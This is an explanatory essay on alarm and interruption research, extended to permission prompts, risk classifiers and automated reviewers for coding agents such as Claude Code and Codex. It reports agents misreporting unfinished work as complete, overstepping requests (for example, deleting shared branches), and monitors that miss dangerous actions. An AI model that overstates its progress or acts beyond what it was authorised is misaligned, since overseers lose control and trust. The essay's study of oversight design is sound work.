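Speech can carry more information than a beep, but it takes time to hear. Stanton and Baber found in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling* that people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to written ones, though they handled the faults about equally well.

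### Events instead of isolated readings

A short signal can be easy to notice but convey very little. During the Apollo 11 moon landing, alarm code 1202 went off, and mission controllers asked one another what it meant. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, explain that memorising the codes wouldn't have been enough, because the same code could mean a trivial problem or a reason to abandon the landing. Controllers had therefore written themselves rules, such as ignoring certain alarms that occurred only once, or that recurred while the other indicators looked normal.

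Their other example is a message that valve X is closed. An operator who knows nothing else learns only the valve's position. If the valve should be open in the current mode, the message reveals a mistake. If the valve is on the only route that supplies a reservoir, the reservoir can't fill. If the reservoir is already low, something has to happen soon, unless another route is available or the plant doesn't need the reservoir now.

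Operators can work all this out for themselves, but it takes attention. Woods and colleagues point out that people looking out of a window see a house, trees and sky, not hundreds of shades of colour. The researchers want displays to organise data in the same way, into events and the relationships between them. Extra marks on a screen can reduce clutter if they help to organise the rest, so showing less data isn't necessarily the answer.

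A display of isolated values might show a tank's level as "62%", while an event display might show that the tank has been filling for 20 minutes with no outflow and will be full in 12. An operator can judge the second message almost at once because it includes the trend, the likely cause and the time left. After the Milford Haven explosion, the HSE similarly recommended displays that compare what enters part of a plant with what leaves it.

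An alarm's meaning also depends on what the operator is thinking. During normal operation, a low-pressure alarm suggests something has started to go wrong. If the operator is already repairing what she believes is a leak, the same alarm may show that the repair isn't working and that her diagnosis is wrong. An agent would need some idea of her diagnosis to know which message to send.

Woods and colleagues base their argument on case studies of control rooms, cockpits and operating rooms. These cases show convincingly that isolated readings can mislead people, but they don't measure how much an event display would help.

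### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of interruption

Software can weigh some of this numerically. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out a method for email at Microsoft. The software estimates the probability that the user is in each of several states, such as writing, browsing or talking to a visitor, and the cost of an interruption in each. The expected interruption cost is

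sum over states of (probability of the state × cost of interrupting in that state)

An immediate alert is valuable because it saves the user from finding the message late. With a constant cost per minute of delay, its value is

average cost of delay per minute × minutes until the user would have looked anyway

The software should send the alert if this value is greater than the expected interruption cost.

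The same method could work in a control room. Suppose a tank starts filling faster than usual. The control system estimates a 20% chance that a valve has stuck, in which case each minute of delay costs 22 points. Otherwise the rise is a routine surge, and each minute costs 2 points. The average cost of delay is

0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 2 = 6 points a minute

The operator would look at that screen in about three minutes anyway, so an immediate alert is worth 18 points. There is a 75% chance that she is entering a series of valve settings, when an interruption would lose 20 points, and a 25% chance that she is free, when it would lose nothing. The expected loss is therefore 15 points, so sending the alert immediately gains 3 points on average.

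Waiting until she finishes may be better still. If she will be free in 40 seconds on average, the delay loses 4 points, compared with 20 for interrupting her immediately.

Horvitz and colleagues also consider combining several messages into one alert, so that the system interrupts the user only once. The combined alert takes longer to read, and messages about the same subject may be worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

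### How long to hold a message

Waiting is risky because the operator may stay busy while the problem gets worse. Achloptas and Horvitz's *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* proposes holding an alert until the person is free or a deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

Each extra second of waiting adds to the cost of delay, but it also gives the operator a chance to finish, which would save the interruption cost. If she is equally likely to finish in any given second, waiting is worthwhile as long as

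growth in the cost of delay per second < interruption cost / average time until she is free

In the example, the right-hand side is 20/40, or 0.5 points a second. For the tank, the harm from delay grows by only 0.1 points a second, so the system should wait for as long as she takes. A deadline makes sense only if delay becomes more harmful as time passes.

Suppose the tank is nearly full, so a delay of t seconds loses t²/240 points. The loss is 15 points after one minute, 60 after two and 135 after three. It grows at a rate of t/120 points per second. That rate reaches 0.5 after 60 seconds, so the deadline should be 60 seconds.

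| Policy when the operator is busy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Alert her immediately | 20 points |
| Wait until she is free, but no more than 60 seconds | 10.4 points |
| Wait until she is free, however long it takes | 13.3 points |

She would be free before the deadline 78% of the time. The deadline would fall to 15 seconds if either the penalty for an interruption were only 5 points or the harm from delay grew four times as fast.

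Achloptas and Horvitz analysed 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three business days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two, which suggests that short deadlines could be enough.

Messages would wait a little longer than this suggests. Achloptas and Horvitz also re-analysed data from an earlier study that had filmed two people at work, and estimated the average wait for a message that arrives during a busy spell as half the average length of a spell. That is correct only if all spells are equally long. When lengths vary, a message is more likely to arrive during a long spell, which makes the average wait longer. The spells in the larger study varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, which implies an average wait of about 53 seconds.

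"Busy" was also loosely defined. Participants wrote their own rules, based on which program was active and whether software detected conversation in the office. Someone who briefly opened another program to look up a number could count as free while still deep in thought. The participants were also office workers, and a surgeon or a pilot on approach may stay busy much longer, so a deadline based on the Microsoft data would often interrupt them.

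### Interrupting at breakpoints

Another approach is to look for natural pauses in the work. Psychologists call the boundary between two steps of a task a breakpoint. People tend to agree on where these boundaries are, and someone who has just finished a step probably has less to keep in mind.

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, asked 25 people to mark the boundaries in recordings of computer tasks. They then interrupted 16 students who were editing text, summarising a video or searching the web. A full-screen window showed a news item, and the student had to choose a headline for it. The window appeared at a predicted best moment (such as just after a correction), at a predicted worst moment (such as in the middle of typing) or at random.

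Students reported 56% more annoyance, 49% more frustration and 55% more time pressure when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. (The paper's introduction calls the annoyance result a 56% reduction from the worst moment to the best, but a 56% increase from best to worst corresponds to a 36% reduction.) They also rated the software 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long they took to finish a task or return to it.

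Ordinary alarms arrive at moments unrelated to the operator's work, so the comparison with random interruptions matters more. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but only the difference in time pressure was significant. Some of the contrast with the worst moments arose because the window in the video task covered the video while it was playing.

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, found a clearer effect on performance. They had already measured mental workload during similar tasks from pupil size, since pupils widen with effort. They then interrupted 12 people at the boundaries with the lowest and highest workload, and at random moments.

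| Moment of interruption | Time to resume the task | Annoyance | Respect for the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest workload | 2.1 s | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Highest workload | 6.7 s | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Random | 5.7 s | 2.4 | 2.2 |

People resumed their task about 3.6 seconds sooner when they were interrupted at a moment of low workload than at a random moment. The differences in annoyance narrowly missed statistical significance, but delaying a message by a few seconds still seems to have made it noticeably less disruptive. Someone with 50 interruptions a day would save only about three minutes, but a pilot might badly need a few seconds at a critical moment.

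### From the laboratory to real work

In both experiments, a person watched the participant's screen and sent each interruption by hand. The researchers had also chosen the tasks, so they knew where the pauses would be. An agent would have to find the pauses in whatever task the operator was doing.

Software can detect breakpoints in a person's work to some extent. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well in task recordings not used to train them, but were worse than expected at telling major ones from minor ones. Scheduling notifications at breakpoints still reduced frustration. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a complete system that follows a person's actions on a computer and holds each notification until the next suitable pause.

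Interruptions may be far more disruptive in real work than these experiments suggest. The *Oasis* paper cites field studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to resume their work after an interruption, compared with a few seconds in the laboratory. People probably spent some of that time on other tasks before coming back, so better timing might not save all of it. The same paper reports that in Bailey and Konstan's (2006) laboratory experiment, people interrupted during a task took as much as 27% longer on it and made twice as many errors.

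Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) followed computer users for two weeks of ordinary office work, partly to see whether they would leave email notifications off after trying a period without them. On the whole, users still preferred being interrupted by notifications to checking for new mail themselves.

Horvitz and colleagues' software also reached real offices as Priorities, a system that ranked email by urgency. One of the researchers rated 200 of his own messages, and his ratings correlated at 0.9 with the system's. This suggests that software can learn one person's sense of urgency. But the system used phrases such as "as soon as possible" as clues, and a pressure reading contains no such phrases. The version that employees used widely also lacked the full model of attention, so its use provides little evidence about whether considering how disruptive an interruption would be improves people's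 work.

### Leaving out what the listener already knows

A well-timed message can still waste the operator's attention if it repeats what she already knows. Someone giving directions to a neighbour might just say "left at the old cinema", but a visitor would need every turn. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether people could understand an assistant that adapted its messages to what they already knew.

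The assistant uses a theory of communication called the Rational Speech Act framework. In a common version, a speaker chooses the message with the highest score:

score = ln(probability that the listener understands) − cost of speaking

Suppose drone 3's battery is low. The speaker can say "drone 3, battery low", which takes 2.8 seconds, or just "battery low", which takes 1.7. An alert's score is the natural log of the chance that the listener understands it, minus 0.3 points per second. Everyone understands the full alert, so it scores −0.84. If the listener already expects trouble with drone 3's battery and has an 80% chance of understanding the short alert, it scores −0.73, so the speaker should use it. If she has no idea which of four drones it means, her chance is 25%, and the short alert scores −1.90. The planner in the experiment planned a whole sequence of alerts, because a long message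 about one problem could delay the next.

Each of the 114 participants watched 24 numbers on a screen, six for each of four drones, and had to click on any that became critical. A scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. No colours or flashes drew attention to them. Before each scene, a briefing described some of the problems to come. The briefings covered 26 of 35 problems in ten of the scenes and 10 of 35 in the other ten.

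The planner assisted 58 participants. The other 56 had a baseline assistant that named every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. Both assistants had about the same total speaking time. In one scene, the briefing covered an altitude problem on drone 1, a battery problem on drone 2 and a wind problem on drone 3, but it didn't mention that drone 4 would enter a no-fly zone. The baseline announced the altitude and battery problems and had time left only for a beep. The planner said "altitude", then named drone 4's no-fly zone in full, then said "battery".

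| | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems caught, briefing covered most | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems caught, briefing covered few | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems outside the briefing that the assistant announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Problems in the briefing that the assistant announced | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Scenes in which participants found the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

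The planner helped most when the briefing had covered few of the problems. In those scenes, participants with the planner caught 11.5 percentage points more of the problems and responded about half a second sooner. When the briefing had covered most of the problems, the 3.3-point gain and the difference in speed were not significant.

Participants rated the task as no more demanding or frustrating with the planner. Their ratings of mental demand were slightly lower with it, and the margin of error allowed for at most a small increase. They also rated the planner higher for telling them what they needed to know, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

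People usually understood the short alerts. Their first click was right 93% of the time, whereas random guessing among the numbers the alert could mean would be right 29% of the time. They reached the right number about half a second sooner than with a full alert when timed from the start of the alert, but 0.6 seconds later when timed from its end, presumably because they had to work out the missing part.

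That 29% figure overstates how hard the inference was. Even without a briefing, someone who hears "battery low" needs to read only four numbers to find the critical one. Prior knowledge did contribute, since participants were more likely to click first on a number they had expected to become critical, even after the analysis allowed for the value on the screen. But the experiment doesn't show how many of the correct clicks depended on prior knowledge.

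### Where the gain came from

Das and colleagues expected prior knowledge to help people more with the planner than with the baseline, since a well-briefed listener can fill in more of what a message leaves out. They found the opposite, and their list of alerts helps explain why. In seven of the ten scenes with little briefing, the planner used no shortened alerts. It named two problems in full, as the baseline did, but chose ones that the briefing had left out.

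So where the planner helped most, it helped mainly by choosing different problems to announce. A much simpler assistant that announced unfamiliar problems first might have achieved much of the gain. Das and colleagues acknowledge that selection, timing and wording varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The baseline was also fairly weak. It gave every problem the same priority and always ran out of time before the late ones, so it announced none of the problems that began in the fourth or fifth of a scene's seven steps. Participants caught 47% of those. The planner announced 83% of them, and participants caught 90%. Many real alarm systems at least rank alarms by priority, though the ranking was little use at Milford Haven.

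Problems came every few seconds, which left little time to speak. An alarm flood is similar, so the results are encouraging for that case. When there is one alarm an hour, an agent has time to name the problem in full, and shortening the message would save about a second.

The planner also didn't reliably improve people's understanding of the scene afterwards. One participant reported forgetting each problem as the next came up. That may not matter if the operator only has to act in time, but it could matter a great deal to a nurse who has to explain the night's events to the next shift.

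### When the agent is wrong about what someone knows

The planner had accurate information about its listeners because the researchers wrote the briefings. Its schedule for each scene was the same for every participant, so it couldn't adjust if someone missed an alert. A real agent would have to infer what a person knows from what she has looked at, clicked on or heard, and it can easily get this wrong. The attitude indicator in front of the captain of China Airlines 006 showed a growing bank for about 50 seconds, and an agent that assumed he knew whatever was displayed would have stayed silent.

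The rule for deciding whether an alert is worthwhile also determines how confident an agent should be that the operator remembers a problem before leaving it out. Even when the experiment's briefing covered most problems, participants showed that they remembered it on only 88% of trials. If there is a 12% chance that an operator has forgotten a problem, silence is justified only if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as an unnecessary message. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure that the operator remembers. The best argument for the planner's choices is that when there is time for only one of two messages, the decision to send one must also account for the harm from leaving out the other.

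Shortening a message is safer than omitting it. If an operator hears "battery low" and doesn't know which battery, she can check. If she hears nothing, she can't tell whether the agent withheld the message as redundant, delayed it until a better moment, or failed to detect the problem. The agent may also withhold the one alarm that would have shown her that her diagnosis was wrong, because the alarm seemed redundant under that diagnosis.

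A deadline limits the damage from misjudging how busy someone is, because the message still arrives, even if late. Messages that an agent omits as unnecessary have no such protection. A designer could provide it by having the agent watch for a response and state the problem in full if the operator hasn't acted in time. The operator could also have a list of everything the agent has held back, like the list of shelved alarms that ISA-18.2 requires. Das and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that deliberately makes the agent's estimate of the listener's knowledge less accurate. Until then, their results show what an agent could achieve with nearly perfect information about its listener.

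### The privacy cost of sensing attention

Better estimates of attention require closer observation of people. Horvitz and colleagues' system used the sound in a person's office, keyboard and mouse activity, and an online calendar. The telephone system that supplied Achloptas and Horvitz's data logged each person's computer activity with timestamps and periodically uploaded the log to a server. The participants had agreed to this, and the researchers worked with anonymous data.

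Employees might reasonably object to working under such a system permanently. A record that shows when a nurse is free to take an alert also shows how long she was idle, and a manager could use it to judge her. A microphone at a nurses' station would pick up conversations about patients, who haven't agreed to this. If people change how they work because they feel watched, the agent's estimates may get worse.

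Some designs need much less information. A computer could process the sound and keystrokes itself, delete them, and send the alarm system only the word "busy" or "free". Detecting breakpoints requires a record of the operator's actions on the computer, but no microphone or camera. She could also press a button when she doesn't want interruptions, and the setting could expire after a set time in case she forgets to switch it off. That reveals the least about her, but it gives her one more thing to remember when she is busiest.

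## Software agents that stop to ask for permission or help

A coding agent can observe far more context than a bedside monitor can, including the developer's request, her files and a record of everything the agent has done. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, receives the result and proposes the next one. The agent may stop to ask for permission or to ask what the developer wants. Despite having this context, two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, started out with fixed rules about which types of action need permission.

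### One task under four rules

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "fix the login test and clean up old branches". Branches (separate lines of work on a program) can exist on her computer and on a server she shares with colleagues. She means the ones on her computer. The agent edits the login code, runs the tests, lists the branches and prepares to delete 12 from the shared server.

Under fixed rules, the type of action determines whether an agent stops to ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that by default Claude Code asks before running a command or changing a file. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and its access to the network, and it asks only when an action would exceed those limits. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve such an action once or approve its type for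 the whole session.

A second method is for the agent to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. That confidence can be a percentage the model outputs, or the share of repeated runs that produce the same action.

A third approach is to have another model judge the risk. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic describes a very similar case from its own incident log, and says auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches.

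Finally, the agent can notice that the request is unclear and ask about it before starting. The table shows where the agent would stop under each method, using Claude Code's original rules and invented confidence levels.

| Step | Fixed rules | Confidence below 75% | Judgement of risk | Question about the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | – | – | – | Asks which branches |
| Read the login code | – | – | – | – |
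| Edit the login code (70% confident) | Asks | Asks | – | – |
| Run the tests (99%) | Asks | – | – | – |
| List the branches (99%) | Asks | – | – | – |
| Delete shared branches (80%) | Asks | – | Blocks | No longer proposed |

The fixed rules produce four prompts, and only the last one matters. The confidence cut-off stops the agent at the wrong step because it leaves out how long a mistake would take to undo. If a question takes two minutes of the developer's time and a bad edit takes one minute to undo, a 30% chance of a bad edit means an average loss of 0.3 minutes, so the agent should carry on. If restoring the branches would take three hours, a 20% chance of deleting the wrong ones means an average loss of 36 minutes, so the agent should ask. The model's confidence may also be about the wrong thing, such as whether the command will work rather than whether the developer wants it.

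The risk classifier stops the agent at the right step, usually without interrupting anyone. It returns the refusal with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. Auto mode turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Asking the question at the start takes the least effort here, but the agent must recognise that "old branches" has two meanings.

### Approving without reading

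Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic gave no sample size for either figure.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99% of the proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 99% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's automated reviewer, which evaluates every request to leave the sandbox, approves about 99% of them. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, although plans may be wrong more often than commands.

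An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This resembles alarm fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor randomised when the command appeared, testers who got through more prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

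These testers would also have added little as a second check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They were using a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own work. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the alternative it wanted to replace, and it did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment.

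People do better when they are looking for threats. In a browser game by the blogger Alex Wauters, players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, but about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to find them. Some players caught every threat by blocking nearly everything. Only 20.8% caught them all while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

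Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code later won't reveal it.

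Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of developers who weren't aware of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts.

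Part of the problem is that approval prompts can leave out information users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for an informed decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show just the raw command on a single line.

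Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines of code that would change, less often approved actions without close review. This difference appeared for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secret files. Diffs may make checking easier, or careful developers may be more likely to read them.

### Turning the prompts off

Developers can stop the prompts altogether, much as hospital staff silence a monitor. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people who use agents about their habits before a usability study. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so an agent shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

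As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to allow certain commands automatically, according to Anthropic. In most cases the rule allowed almost anything, because it covered every program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive Claude Code use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. According to a summary by Cosmic, a software company, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

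Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which is closer to how an operator supervises a plant. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that the default settings require approval, so some of the change may be users adjusting the settings to match preferences they already had.

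### Replacing the prompt with a judgement of risk

An automated reviewer can remove nearly all the interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the fixed rules, but the reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

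That is a large reduction, but its safety depends on the reviewer. The reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent did more than the user had authorised.

Anthropic tested its classifier on real cases in March 2026, before the improvements it described in August. The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking, and the second reasons through whatever the first flagged.

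| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage raises d′ from about 2.9 to about 3.6, so it does more than move the cut-off. The first column comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff, but the second comes from only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Most of the blocks could still be false. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the full classifier would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of 10,000. While 40 false alarms in a hospital would interrupt staff 40 times, a false block usually means only that the agent has to make one more attempt, and the developer may never notice.

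In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had turned off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reads every prompt.

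Its August comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 favoured auto mode. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If the system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

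### Guessing instead of asking

Even a perfect permission system can't stop an agent from doing the wrong job with permitted actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, which is the problem that rules based on the type of action are meant to prevent.

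If nobody notices the misunderstanding, the developer learns about it when the work is finished. She may not learn even then, since 41% of the developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This is like an alarm that fires too late, although the agent may have had enough information to ask at the start.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of 500,000 interactive sessions found that, on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the main reasons Claude stopped by itself: to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather diagnostic information (21%), and to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%).

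These figures show how often the agent asked, but not how often it should have. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, and an agent asks about 80% of those and 15% of the clear ones. It would ask 80 useful questions and 135 needless ones, and it would guess on the other 20 ambiguous requests without asking. Its overall question rate of 21.5% doesn't separate useful questions from needless ones or count the ambiguous requests it missed. To measure both errors, people have to judge which requests were ambiguous, including those the agent didn't ask about. Some benchmarks for clarification questions score how much of the missing information an agent obtains and how many exchanges that takes, but an agent could do well on both and still ask needless questions when requests are clear.

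In the same survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code. Among those who had intervened over a misunderstanding, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguity, compared with 40% of the rest. These are stated preferences, and a developer who wants a check-in may still approve the agent's request without reading it.

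### Short waits while the agent works

An agent that might stop at any moment also affects what people do while it runs. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) describes interviews with 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Their agents often ran for a few minutes at a time, but one participant said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

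Ten of the 12 people often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped it after noticing it was looking in the wrong folder, but most found its running record hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they intended. A message when the agent finishes or needs help would spare people from watching for those moments, but wouldn't help them catch a wrong assumption early.

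Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It reads what the agent is doing and lists decisions the agent has made without being told, along with ideas to consider. It can't change the agent's work, and the user can ignore it. They designed it this way because the people they interviewed wanted help that stays in the background and doesn't pop up.

Sixteen people then prototyped a web application and generated a video, with and without Sidecar. With it, their attention felt less fragmented and they spent less time away from the task. They also noticed choices they had not specified, which they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. But their mental workload went up, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the most tiring.

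Sidecar therefore lets the agent guess and keep working instead of stopping to ask, and the developer can see the guess in time to correct it. This suits choices that are easy to reverse, but the agent would still need to ask before deleting the shared branches.

### When the agent can give reasons

Unlike a bedside alarm, a coding agent can explain why it is asking to run a command. Lees and Lee found that drivers trusted unnecessary warnings more when they could see the cause, so giving reasons might make permission prompts more useful, though it might also make people agree too readily.

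Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this kind of influence in a randomised trial in October 2026 (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

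Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. The trial also concerned choices of method, and developers might be more suspicious of a request to delete files. But it shows that a developer's agreement may be weak evidence that she has judged the matter independently. Anthropic accounted for a similar risk by designing its classifier not to see the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action.

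### Actions that can be undone

An unanswered permission prompt is also usually less dangerous than an unanswered alarm. A patient may get worse if nobody responds to the alarm, whereas an agent waiting for permission does nothing, so a slow answer usually just wastes time. The safety problem is that people may approve requests carelessly.

Many of a coding agent's actions are also reversible. Developers normally keep earlier versions of their code, so auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, which fits the cost rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. That would help with the branches, since "delete" can describe a local action that affects only the developer or a shared one that affects the whole team.

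### One person, several agents

Developers increasingly run several agents at once, so they get more approval requests. Suppose each agent takes two actions a minute and 7.2% of them need approval, as in OpenAI's snapshot. One agent would stop about every seven minutes, and five would together stop about every 83 seconds. The EEMUA guide for industrial plants calls even one alarm every two minutes probably too demanding. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, the five agents would together stop to ask about once every five and a half hours.

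By then, the developer may have little idea what that agent has been doing. Wu and colleagues found that 58% of developers considered it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of all respondents both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as highly demanding. This resembles the irony Bainbridge described in process plants.

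In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) describes a further step in which a manager agent delegates work to other agents, checks the results and returns only the decisions a person must make. This could prevent too many prompts, but the manager needs its own rule for what a person must decide. If that rule is wrong, the developer may never learn that a decision was needed.

### What carries over from alarm research

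Anthropic's experiment is the most direct test of whether people stop noticing danger after many harmless requests. It supports the idea but can't separate desensitisation from rational discounting, because every earlier prompt was safe. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving two groups the same number of prompts, but including some that clearly deserved rejection in only one group. If detection fell equally in both groups, desensitisation would be the better explanation.

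The idea that working with agents makes people complacent has less support. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Without the comparison group, this would have looked like the complacency that aviation researchers describe. The study measured code reviews, so it doesn't show how people respond to permission prompts.

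Other findings are still only assumed to apply to software agents. Office workers resumed their tasks more easily when they were interrupted at a breakpoint, but Pu and colleagues tested what people do while waiting, not when an agent should ask. Likelihood alarms improved decisions in a simulated chemical plant, and a prompt could similarly show how risky an action is. However, none of these studies compared graded prompts with ordinary ones.

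The most important assumption is that people will read prompts more carefully if they get fewer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports whether users of its automated reviewer make better decisions about the few requests that still reach them. Users might decide better because each request is now unusual, or they might approve whatever reaches them because they assume the reviewer has already dealt with anything dangerous.
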